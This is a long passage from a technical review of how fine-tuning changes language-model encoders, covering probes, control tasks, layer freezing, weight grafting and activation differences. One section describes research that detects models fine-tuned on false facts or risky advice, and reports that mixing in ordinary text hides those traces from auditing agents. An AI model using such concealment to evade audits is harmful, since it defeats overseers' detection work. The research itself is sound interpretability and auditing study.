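The ranking reversed, so the original comparison was a poor guide to what BERT can do after fine-tuning. The reversal is weaker evidence about where the task information sits. The extra layer between BERT's encoder and its head normally comes from pretraining, but here it started from random weights, and Häffner and colleagues froze it with the rest. Their 0.60 therefore measures pretrained features after a random transformation. Wang also cut the learning rate by a factor of 100 and halved the number of training epochs, so freezing wasn't the only difference between the runs. The last gain, from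 0.77 to 0.80, came from no longer truncating the 13% of reports longer than 256 tokens, which is unrelated to the encoder or the head.

Despite these disadvantages, the frozen encoder reached more than three quarters of the R² that full fine-tuning reached on the same inputs. Wang was writing to correct a ranking and didn't report a probe on the fine-tuned encoder, which would have completed the comparison.

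### Few labels, and better ways of reading the encoder

Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-tuning a Classifier Help in Low-budget Scenarios?*, separated the representation from the classifier more carefully. They compared logistic regression with full fine-tuning of BERT, each with and without pretraining. With pretraining, logistic regression used the mean of the token vectors from BERT's second-to-last layer. Without pretraining, logistic regression used counts of words and short phrases, and BERT started from random weights.

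The "few labels" columns give the average score over training sets of 100 to 1,000 texts. The scores are accuracy for the two sentiment datasets, IMDB and Sentiment140, and F1 for the two toxicity datasets. F1 combines the share of toxic comments that a model finds with the share of its flagged comments that are actually toxic.

| Dataset | Few labels: word counts | Few labels: frozen BERT | Few labels: fine-tuned BERT | All labels: word counts | All labels: frozen BERT | All labels: fine-tuned BERT |
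|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment140 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia Toxicity | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Civil Comments | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

With few labels, fine-tuning the encoder helped a little on IMDB, made almost no difference on two other datasets and hurt performance on Civil Comments. Pretraining mattered far more. BERT with random starting weights averaged 0.50 on IMDB, which is chance level, so a few hundred labels were not enough to learn the features from scratch.

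With all the labels, fine-tuning was ahead on three of the four datasets, by as much as 0.13. More surprisingly, plain word counts beat frozen BERT on both toxicity datasets. One likely reason is that a linear classifier on 768 averaged numbers has few weights to adjust, while a classifier on word counts has at least one for every word and can keep learning from hundreds of thousands of labels. So the claim that "the pretrained encoder already had the information" may be true for a given encoder and task at 500 labels but false at 500,000. With few labels, the result partly means that there were too few to teach the encoder anything better.

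The probe itself can also limit s₀. Uddin and colleagues use several methods to read a frozen RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, with 512 training labels. Some of these methods place the text in a template with a blank, such as "It was ___", and take the hidden state at the blank, where pretraining trained the model to collect information about the missing word. Their full system combines 16 such templates and the top 12 layers, and selects from 113 candidate classifiers, some nonlinear.

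| Method | 11 development datasets | 6 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer, plain text | 87.21% | 63.00% |
| Linear probe, last layer, one template | 90.09% | 68.83% |
| Linear probe, 12 layers, 16 templates | 92.46% | 67.37% |
| Full system on the frozen encoder | 93.77% | 70.74% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.22% | 70.21% |

On the development datasets, full fine-tuning beat the ordinary probe by six points, and a linear probe given more input closed more than five points of that gap. Those datasets also influenced the system's design, so the held-out results are the fairer test. There, the linear probe with more input closed only about 60% of the gap, although the full system still slightly outperformed fine-tuning.

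Fine-tuning still made the encoder's task information easier to use. The full system runs the encoder 17 times for each text, which no ordinary task head does. Measured by what a linear head on the last layer can use, fine-tuning added about six points on the development datasets. But a good part of the information behind that gain was already in the pretrained encoder, in other layers or available only with the right prompt, and fine-tuning brought it to where the head could use it. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may still be beyond what any readout can recover. With 8,192 labels on the held-out datasets, fine-tuning through a template beat the frozen system by 1.30 points, and Uddin and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this gain requires changing the encoder.

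### Information that moves between tokens

A rise from s₀ to s₁ can also come from information moving within a layer. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained 390 linear probes on 12 pretrained and fine-tuned encoders. The encoders were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer). They probed each layer once with the first token's vector and once with the mean of all token vectors.

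One probe had to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. Fine-tuning on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, should help with this task, and it seemed to. In BERT's upper six layers, the probe's accuracy rose by 4.73 points with first-token pooling but only 1.45 with mean pooling. The gains were 5.35 and 1.74 points for RoBERTa, and 3.39 and 0.66 for ALBERT. In BERT's lower layers, accuracy hardly changed with either pooling method.

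The 4.73-point gain probably arose mostly because fine-tuning copied word-order information that the other tokens already carried into the first token, the only one the task head reads. If the encoder had instead learned that much about word order, most of the gain should also have appeared in the mean of the token vectors. The attention patterns in RoBERTa are consistent with copying. After fine-tuning with first-token pooling, the first token spread its attention over many more tokens in the last three layers. This spread changed little when the model was fine-tuned with mean pooling, where the head reads every token.

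The improvement is real for a head that reads only the first token, because the information is now where the head can use it. But it isn't evidence that the encoder learned about word order from the labels. Running the probe with both pooling rules is an easy way to distinguish information that moved to the first token from information learned from the labels, and it requires only a second set of pooled vectors.

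Fine-tuning on film reviews had the opposite effect, lowering the word-order probe's score in BERT's upper layers by 4.63 points with first-token pooling and 3.24 with mean pooling. Since most of the drop remained with mean pooling, information moving between tokens can't explain most of it. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the information was gone or a linear probe just couldn't recover it.

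### Probes that miss a large difference

The word-order probes tested a property related to the fine-tuning task instead of the task itself. Many studies do this, but such probes can miss changes that greatly affect the task. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) fine-tuned BERT to answer questions about a passage, and also trained the same answering layers on a frozen BERT. Freezing the encoder cut the question-answering scores by 50 to 70 percent, yet probes for parts of speech, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing) showed no discernible difference between the encoders.

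To rule out the possibility that the questions didn't require any grammar, the researchers turned to Quoref, a dataset of questions that were written to require coreference resolution. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 69.53 and the frozen one 10.23. The researchers then removed questions that a simple rule could answer, along with those that either model still got right after random strings had replaced the pronouns. The scores fell to 38.38 and 6.76, still a wide gap. On the coreference probe, the two encoders scored 83.11 and 81.68, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

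The probe showed little difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders largely because of its dataset. Always answering "these two do not refer to the same thing" is right 78.33% of the time, and the pretrained encoder scored 81.2%, less than three points higher. On the harder pairs, those that do refer to the same thing, Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that the best fine-tuned encoder led the pretrained one by 13.27 points, compared with 1.93 overall. Earlier studies, including one by Merchant and colleagues (2020), had used the same probing data and concluded that fine-tuning leaves grammatical knowledge unchanged.

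The safest way to find where task information sits is to train a probe on the task's own labels. Probing instead for a skill that the task supposedly needs also assumes that the model uses the skill and that the probe's dataset can measure it. Here the first assumption looked reasonable, but the second did not hold.

### Controls: random encoders

Training the same probe on a copy of the encoder with random weights, the baseline that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues used, gives a floor for the score. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, place three conditions on one scale. They pretrained small text-generating models on Wikipedia and tested them on questions about semantic roles, such as "Who took a walk?". Their largest model scored an F1 of 26.1 with random layers, 44.7 with frozen pretrained layers and 65.8 after full fine-tuning. Pretraining's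 share of the total gain is:

(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47

The share was higher for their smallest model, at 0.60, even though pretraining helped that model less. As model size increased, the gain from pretraining rose from 12.1 to 18.6 points, but the gain from fine-tuning rose faster, from 8.2 to 21.1, which lowered the share. It is safer to report both gains than the share alone.

The input token table stayed trainable even in the frozen condition. The models had not been trained to use the marker that separates question from sentence for that purpose, and a fixed table would have kept them from handling the format. The random baseline also had a trainable table, so the comparison is fair, but a linear probe alone would score below 44.7 on these models.

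### Controls: tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

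On ELMo, a language model older than BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so it mainly improved the probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer scored higher than the second on real tags, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher, perhaps because words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

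Whole-text classification needs a different version of the random-label control. Texts rarely repeat, so if each text gets its own random label, nothing carries over to the test set and every probe scores at chance. The random labels have to be assigned to something that several texts share, such as the film in a set of film reviews. A probe that learns random labels per film is recognising films, and may be doing the same on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses similar controls on hidden states from a model's written reasoning, where the shared attribute is the position in the chain. One control gives each position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this second control, so they had picked up more than position.

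*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out a weakness in this method. The method assumes that the encoder can't contain the answer to a control task, but encoders represent the identity of each word, which is all the control task requires. A probing method that did well by other tests scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags and so looked unselective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, takes low selectivity to mean that one can't tell what the probe used. This interpretation is preferable because low selectivity doesn't show that the encoder lacks the property.

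### Controls: matched probes, and two encoders for brain recordings

Both encoders must also get equally good probes. Text studies rarely check this in detail. The most thorough check is an EEG study, *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026), which re-examined a claim about seizure detection with two pretrained encoders, BIOT and CBraMod. Dani and Liebe (2026) had reported that further training of the last block on unlabelled recordings raised the area under the ROC curve by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod, compared with a probe on the frozen encoder. This score is the chance, in percent, that a random seizure segment ranks above a random normal one, so guessing scores 50.

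The released code loaded the pretrained weights for the frozen probe but, by default, started the further training from random weights. It also wrongly took CBraMod's features from a layer that reconstructs the input signal, and it left dropout on. Correcting only those last two errors, a two-line change, raised the frozen CBraMod's score from about 64 to 92. With the pretrained weights and a proper probe, the further training lowered BIOT's score by 0.6 points and raised CBraMod's by 0.01.

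On a second set of recordings, from Siena, the further training still seemed to improve BIOT's score by 9.2 points. Johny and Sankoorikal then gave both versions the same search over 30 probe settings, with up to 500 epochs instead of 10. The frozen encoder's score rose from 51.3 to 73.6 and the gain shrank to 1.7, with an uncertainty range that included zero once they allowed for overlap between the training sets. The original probe had not trained for long enough. Further training on random noise instead of brain recordings had produced 7.6 of the 9.2 points, another sign that the encoder had learned little about brains.

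They also fine-tuned both encoders fully on the seizure labels. These are the scores on the original test split:

| Encoder | Frozen, new probe | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 55.0 | 87.5 |
| CBraMod | 92.0 | 85.0 |

The same fine-tuning recipe raised one encoder far above its frozen probe but left CBraMod seven points below its own. CBraMod's negative s − s₀ means that a linear classifier on the pretrained features did better than the whole fine-tuned model. Only one recipe was tested, and a gentler one might have done less damage, but the published score for fine-tuned CBraMod, 88.9, is also below the frozen probe's 92.0.

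A random-weight control undermines BIOT's rise of 32.5 points as evidence that fine-tuning put the task information into the encoder. A probe on a BIOT with random weights scored 90.1 on this split, higher than the fine-tuned model. The frozen score of 55.0 was also low partly because the probe was poorly trained; better tuning cut the lead of the random features from 35 points to 12. The test set held only two patients. Across five different divisions of the patients, random features had no consistent advantage, and fine-tuning raised BIOT by 17.7 points over the same briefly trained probe.

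## Evidence from measuring, freezing and resetting layers

A probe on the encoder's output can show that fine-tuning made task information easier to use, but it can't show which layers did the work. To find out, researchers either compare a layer's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, or interfere with some of the layers and measure how well the model still does its task. Each method answers a different question:

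| Method | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | Compares a layer's hidden states before and after fine-tuning | How much did this layer's output change? |
| Freezing | Holds the lower layers fixed and fine-tunes the rest | How many layers have to change? |
| Truncation | Removes the upper layers and fine-tunes what remains | How many layers does the task need? |
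| Partial reinitialisation | Gives some layers random weights, then fine-tunes everything | How much do those layers' pretrained weights help? |
| Grafting | Copies some fine-tuned weights into the pretrained encoder | Which changed weights are enough for the task? |

### Representational similarity analysis

Comparing the vectors number by number has a drawback, because merely rotating them all together would change every number but not what a linear head can do. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids this by comparing how each encoder arranges the same inputs relative to one another:

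1. Run the same n inputs through both encoders and save their vectors from the chosen layer.
2. For each encoder, compute the similarity of every pair of inputs, for example the cosine between their vectors. This gives two n × n matrices.
3. Keep the entries above the diagonal, so that each pair counts once, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

A score near 1 means that inputs with similar representations in one encoder mostly have similar representations in the other. The method needs no labels and no training, so it avoids the risk of overfitting a probe.

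Because RSA ignores the labels, its score can stay high when fine-tuning adds information about the label and fall when it adds none. Suppose the pretrained vectors have length 1 and point in random directions within 767 of the 768 dimensions, unrelated to the label. Fine-tuning then sets the last dimension to +0.1 for positive texts and −0.1 for negative ones. A linear head can now reach 100% accuracy instead of 50%, but each cosine has moved by only about 0.01 and the RSA score is still about 0.96. If fine-tuning instead sets the last dimension to +0.5 or −0.5 at random, the score drops to about 0.14, although the vectors still contain no information about the label.

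### Which layers change, and which have to

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) combined RSA with probes, freezing and truncation. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. In dependency parsing, it links each word to the word it depends on grammatically.

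Probes for eight linguistic properties showed little change after fine-tuning. Training on MNLI lowered their F1 by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and training on SQuAD lowered it by at most 2.9. Training on parsing raised the score for phrase structure by 4.4 points and lowered the score for relations between entities by 2.5. For comparison, an encoder with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained one. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning does not erase what BERT learned about language, though Ray Choudhury and colleagues later showed that probes of this type can miss large differences.

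The study used representational similarity analysis (RSA) on 5,000 tokens to measure how much fine-tuning changed each layer of BERT. Because RSA can pick up differences that have no effect on behaviour, the study also repeated BERT's pretraining three times and averaged the results. On Wikipedia sentences, the lowest layers hardly changed for any task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity score of 0.84 with the pretrained model. After SQuAD, the encoder stayed close to the pretrained one through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. After parsing, it began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

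The upper layers may change the most only because they are nearest the loss and receive the largest gradients, so these scores don't show that the task needs changes there. Freezing layers during fine-tuning tests whether it does. On MNLI, accuracy held up until freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, the score dropped clearly once three or fewer layers were free to change. Parsing got worse with fewer layers frozen than either of these tasks, even though earlier probes had found a great deal of grammatical information in the pretrained encoder. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole sentence tree takes additional layers of processing.

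Freezing also has a weakness, because the upper layers start with useful pretrained weights even when they are free to change. Truncation removes those layers. Three layers were then enough to perform comparably to the full model on MNLI, and five were enough on SQuAD, while parsing again needed more.

Fine-tuning on MNLI can succeed when only about the top two of twelve layers are changed, and also in a model that has only the bottom three layers. The task therefore doesn't have to be learned in any particular layer. Each experiment shows where training can make the necessary changes under some restriction, and unrestricted fine-tuning may distribute them differently.

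The amount of change also depended on the text. For encoders fine-tuned on MNLI or SQuAD, Merchant and colleagues found that the upper layers' outputs had changed much more on examples from the same dataset than on Wikipedia sentences, even when the encoder had not seen those examples in training. An encoder's outputs can therefore change a great deal on its first dataset and much less on a second one from another domain, which is one possible reason for a null result on the second.

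### Transferable representations and transferable parameters

Freezing and probing both use pretrained layers as a source of finished features, but a layer can also help as a starting point for training. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) call representations transferable if a simple classifier can do the new task using the frozen hidden states. They call parameters transferable if fine-tuning works better when it starts from them, even if the hidden states they initially produce are useless for the task.

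To measure the second kind, the researchers kept BERT's word table and its first k layers, gave all later layers random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network. They did this for every k from 0 to 12. Unlike truncation, this keeps the network the same size. BERT also adds each layer's input to its output, so the network can learn to bypass a reset layer that hurts its performance.

The tasks were SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive), QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). Each had training sets of 500 and 5,000 examples, and SST-2 and QNLI also had one of 50,000.

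Linear probes on the first six of BERT's twelve layers scored near chance on all three tasks. But keeping those six layers and resetting the other six gave much better results after fine-tuning than resetting all twelve. The lower layers evidently do some processing that a linear classifier can't use directly but that the upper layers can build on once they have been trained.

The amount of data affected which layers helped most. With larger training sets, the early layers usually provided more of the benefit, perhaps because there were enough labels to relearn the later ones. With 500 examples, the benefit of each layer followed the probe scores more closely. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a small dataset allows few useful updates before overfitting begins, so fine-tuning has to rely on features that already exist. This explanation fits the results with few labels in the EEG experiments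 described earlier.

With 5,000 examples, the important layers also differed by task. When the researchers reset or kept blocks of three layers, nearly all the benefit for QNLI came from the first four layers. Performance on SST-2 fell most when the middle layers were reset, and the benefit for CoLA was more evenly spread. Resetting one layer made little difference, except for the first layer on CoLA. Neighbouring layers may do the same work, so this result doesn't show that single layers are useless.

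Most of the benefit of BERT's pretrained weights comes from the way each layer works with the output of the one before it. To test whether the weights help just because their size and spread are convenient for training, Tamkin and colleagues shuffled BERT's layers into random orders before fine-tuning. Each layer kept its pretrained weights, but average performance fell to a little above that of a randomly initialised network. The same orders tended to do well or badly on all three tasks, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83.

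These results mean that the gap between the probe scores on the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders is due to pretraining as well as the labels, since fine-tuning on the same labels would have achieved less from random weights. Measuring pretraining's full contribution also requires fine-tuning an encoder that starts from random weights, as Maye-Lasserre and colleagues did.

### Fine-tuned features in a few directions

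*Diagnosing Transformers*, a pathology study by Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), shows how far an encoder's output can change on a practical task. They fine-tuned five BERT-sized encoders on 2,907 reports about prostate cancer surgery. Two of the four tasks were to extract the primary and secondary Gleason grades, which describe how abnormal the tumour looks. The other two were to determine whether cancer had reached the edge of the removed tissue and whether it had spread to the seminal vesicles. The table gives the average F1 over the four tasks for four of the encoders and a random control.

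| Encoder | Pretraining text | Frozen, new head | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General | 0.493 | 0.924 |
| TNLR | General | 0.378 | 0.913 |
| Clinical BioBERT | General, then medical | 0.487 | 0.959 |
| PubMedBERT | Medical only | 0.494 | 0.913 |
| BERT with random weights | None | 0.421 | – |

The frozen scores predict the fine-tuned scores poorly. TNLR's frozen features did worse than those from a random encoder, yet after fine-tuning TNLR matched PubMedBERT, whose frozen features had scored highest. TNLR's parameters may transfer even though its representations do not, but confirming this would require a fine-tuned score for the random encoder. First-token pooling may also have lowered the frozen scores.

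Hsu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the final layer's first-token vectors after fine-tuning, the first two of 768 components accounted for 95% of the variance on average. Performance also depended on these two components. When the researchers rebuilt the vectors from the smallest components upwards, performance jumped only when they added the two largest.

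The gradients described earlier suggest why so few directions matter. The pathology tasks had two or three classes. With two classes, the loss pushes every text's vector along a single line, and with three, within a plane. These directions would shift if the head's weights changed much during training, but ordinary fine-tuning may hardly change the weights. *IsoBN* (Zhou, Lin and Ren, 2020) compared the head's weights before and after fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA and found a cosine of 0.9997 within the ten main directions of the text vectors. The randomly initialized head more or less fixed the directions, and the encoder learned to arrange the texts along them.

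Tasks with more classes should need more directions, and results from *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (2019) fit that expectation. For a fine-tuned BERT, a classifier using five principal components came within 0.004 points of one using all components on IMDB, which has two classes. The gap was 0.35 points on AG News, which has four classes, and 1.05 on DBpedia, which has fourteen. With 25 components, the DBpedia gap fell to 0.02. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) shows that fine-tuning also tends to move the clusters of different labels apart.

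However, clear clusters in the encoder's output for the training reports don't show whether the encoder learned something that works on new texts. PubMedBERT separated the primary Gleason grades cleanly on the training reports but mixed them on the test reports, and its F1 on that task was only 0.770. One of the three grades made up just 3% of the reports, and Hsu and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting.

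### Grafting fine-tuned weights into the pretrained encoder

Hidden states show what changed in a layer's output, but many different changes in the weights could have caused it. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of changed weights that is enough for the task. If θ_pre holds the pretrained weights, θ_ft the fine-tuned ones, and γ is a list with a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other, the grafted model has the weights:

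θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The researchers first selected the weights that had moved farthest, then adjusted the selection by gradient descent on the task's loss, without retraining the weights themselves.

Most of the grafting experiments used RoBERTa-base and framed classification as filling in a blank. The pretrained word-prediction layer served as the head, and both it and the token table stayed fixed, so everything the model learned had to be in the encoder's layers. With 4,096 examples per class, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) preserved at least 95% of the fine-tuned score on every dataset. On average, the score fell from 92.0 to 91.3 for single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 for sentence pairs. Small grafts worked equally well for models fine-tuned with an ordinary linear head.

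The grafts are further evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Copying only the weights that had changed most worked much less well than copying an equally small set chosen by the search. For most tasks, the selected weights were mainly in the middle layers, whereas Merchant and colleagues had found the largest changes in hidden states near the top. The two studies used different encoders and training methods, but a modest change in the middle layers could well cause a larger change in the hidden states above them.

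The size of the smallest graft that works also depends on the optimiser. The results above come from plain stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, no very small graft performed well unless the training had penalised the total movement of the weights. The search also uses the task's labels, so choosing the weights is itself a mild form of training. A successful graft shows that a few thousand fine-tuned values can be enough when the rest of the network keeps its pretrained values, but not that fine-tuning stored the task only in those few thousand.

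The fine-tuned weights left out of the graft lowered scores on some other datasets. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 88.0% on QNLI but, without further training, only 62.1% on SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs. The grafted version scored 84.7% on QNLI and 80.1% on SNLI. Grafting made little or no difference for closer pairs of datasets, such as two collections of film reviews. All the changes in the QNLI model were in the encoder, and many of them seem to have helped only on QNLI. The poor score on SNLI therefore does not rule out that the model learned the task in the encoder.

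*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) applies the idea to generated text. It switches between pretrained and fine-tuned weights at individual token positions and identifies two pathways through which a model retrieves facts learned during fine-tuning.

The opposite experiment removes components from a working model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of attention heads in Llama and Qwen models and used a regression to estimate each head's importance. Removing the five most important heads for a skill such as arithmetic or programming cut performance on it by up to 60%, while unrelated skills were largely unaffected. But models that kept only the important heads performed poorly. The heads were necessary but not sufficient, so a large loss after removing a component doesn't show that it contained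 the whole skill.

### Decoder models without a new head

Llama and Qwen are decoders, as are most current language models. Their pretrained output layer scores every possible next token, so someone who wants a classifier can train such a model to write "positive" or "negative" without adding a task head. If the output layer stays fixed, anything the model learns has to be in the layers below it, often called the body. For these models, the question is therefore which layers of the body hold the learning, rather than whether the encoder or the head does.

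Several recent studies measure this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which resembles RSA but compares the two similarity matrices using dot products between centred vectors. For the model OLMo2-32B, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports scores that stay above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fall to about 0.94 in the last layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, across four models.

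Fine-tuning can still matter when the similarity score is high. *SliceFine* (2025) found that fine-tuning on MRPC, the paraphrase task, left the hidden states close to the pretrained ones even in the last layer. But in Tomihari and Sato's experiments with RoBERTa, training the encoder gave 15 points higher accuracy on MRPC than freezing it. This comparison is rough because the training methods differed.

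A repeatable measurement does not necessarily show cause. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) examines a case in which fine-tuning changed the third-to-last layer most. The pattern across layers correlated at 0.99 between random seeds and between prompt wordings, but the paper classes this as correlational evidence that identifies a candidate location.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to read what the change from fine-tuning contains. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. Fine-tuning left the output layer unchanged in most of these models. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they computed the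 difference between the two versions' hidden states in the middle layer and averaged it across the texts.

To translate the average difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For each type of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were related to the fine-tuning data. The baking model's tokens included "Culinary". Adding the difference to the hidden states during generation also made the model write text resembling its training data. An AI agent that received these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of 91% of them. An agent without the results identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

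This difference also affected the models' predictions. In three of the models, Minder and colleagues replaced only the part of the hidden state along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data, while replacing parts along randomly chosen differences had almost no effect. On unrelated text, replacing the part along the average difference lowered the loss for two of the three models. The researchers interpret the difference as overfitting to a subject shared by all the training texts.

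A clear trace of this kind is therefore good evidence that the body has learned something, but the absence of one is weak evidence that it has not. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the agents no longer did well, but two of the three models tested had still largely learned the false facts. The third, Llama 3.2 1B, had learned them less well. Broad chat training also left little or no readable trace, although it changes a model's behaviour considerably.

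Two follow-ups from 2026 recover more information. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token on ordinary web text, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning most often boosted. This revealed the subject of the training data better than the activation differences did at every tested mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one. Because the method compares whole models, it can show that something was learned but not in which layer.

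*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies the activation difference at a given layer by a matrix that estimates how a change there would alter the final hidden state, then translates the result into tokens. This should make small differences that later layers amplify stand out more than large ones that have little effect on the final state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead trains a model to describe the differences in ordinary sentences. On models trained on narrowly harmful advice, this approach did not yet match the simpler method of Minder and colleagues, possibly because its descriptions focused more on the format of the training data than on the subject.

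## Evidence from keeping the trained classifier and changing its input

The probes described so far were new classifiers, trained on the vectors they had to classify. The opposite experiment keeps a trained classifier unchanged and changes its input, taking either the vectors from a different encoder or the texts from a different dataset. A good score is strong evidence that the new vectors contain the task information in a form this classifier can use. A poor score shows only that this classifier can't use the new vectors well, and they may still contain everything a new classifier would need.

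### Why a poor score proves little

Suppose an encoder turns each film review into two numbers. The first is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint, and the second is +1 or −1 at random. A classifier head that uses only the first number is always right. A second encoder produces the same two numbers in the opposite order. The old head then uses the random number and scores 50%, while a new head would score 100%. Representational similarity analysis, which ignores such rearrangements, would give these two encoders the maximum score of 1. A third encoder keeps the original order but flips the sign of the first number, so the old head gets every review wrong.

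Usable information depends on the best classifier in a family V. A frozen classifier is only one member of its family, so its loss, L_old, can't be lower than the family's best:

I_V(g(X)→Y) ≥ H_V(Y|∅) − L_old

A low loss from the old classifier therefore guarantees that the vectors contain usable information. A high loss guarantees nothing, since the right-hand side can be zero or negative whatever the vectors contain. To interpret a failure, one has to train a new classifier of the same kind on the same vectors:

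| Old classifier | New classifier | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is usable and lines up with the old classifier |
| Fails | Works | The information is usable but in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of classifier can't use the information, which may still be present |

### The fine-tuned head on the pretrained encoder

The most direct exchange puts the fine-tuned head on the pretrained encoder. O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) did this with RoBERTa-large on several datasets in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*. On three-class SNLI, the fine-tuned head scored 33.7% on the pretrained vectors, about the same as guessing. On Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank in 77 categories, it scored 1.7%. New linear probes on the same last-layer vectors scored 71.2% on SNLI and 64.3% on Banking77, so the pretrained encoder did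 contain useful information for both tasks, which the exchange alone would not have shown.

The failure is less surprising if the head barely moved from its random starting directions, as Zhou and colleagues found for RoBERTa on CoLA. In that case the encoder adapted to the head, so there was no reason to expect the older vectors to suit the head as well.

Replacing the fine-tuned features with pretrained ones worked better with the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions. On a set of aerial scenes, the fine-tuned head scored 73.6% with pretrained features, compared with 92.3% for the whole fine-tuned model. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 24.3% and 96.4%. How well the pretrained and fine-tuned features align evidently depends on the encoder and the dataset.

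### A linear map between the two encoders

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether a single matrix could correct the mismatch. For each training text, they took the first token's hidden state h from one layer of the pretrained encoder and the corresponding vector ĥ from the last layer of the fine-tuned encoder. They chose the matrix W that minimises the average of ‖Wh − ĥ‖² over the training texts and called it a task matrix. For a new text, they computed Wh and passed it to the fine-tuned head. The table gives the accuracies for RoBERTa-large, averaged over five runs.

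| Dataset | Classes | New linear probe | Map and fine-tuned head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 58.9% | 66.0% | 91.4% |
| HANS | 2 | 81.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| BLiMP | 67 | 66.3% | 75.3% | 83.0% |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 79.8% | 84.9% | 95.1% |
| SNLI | 3 | 71.2% | 76.3% | 88.7% |
| ATIS | 18 | 89.3% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Banking77 | 77 | 64.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% |

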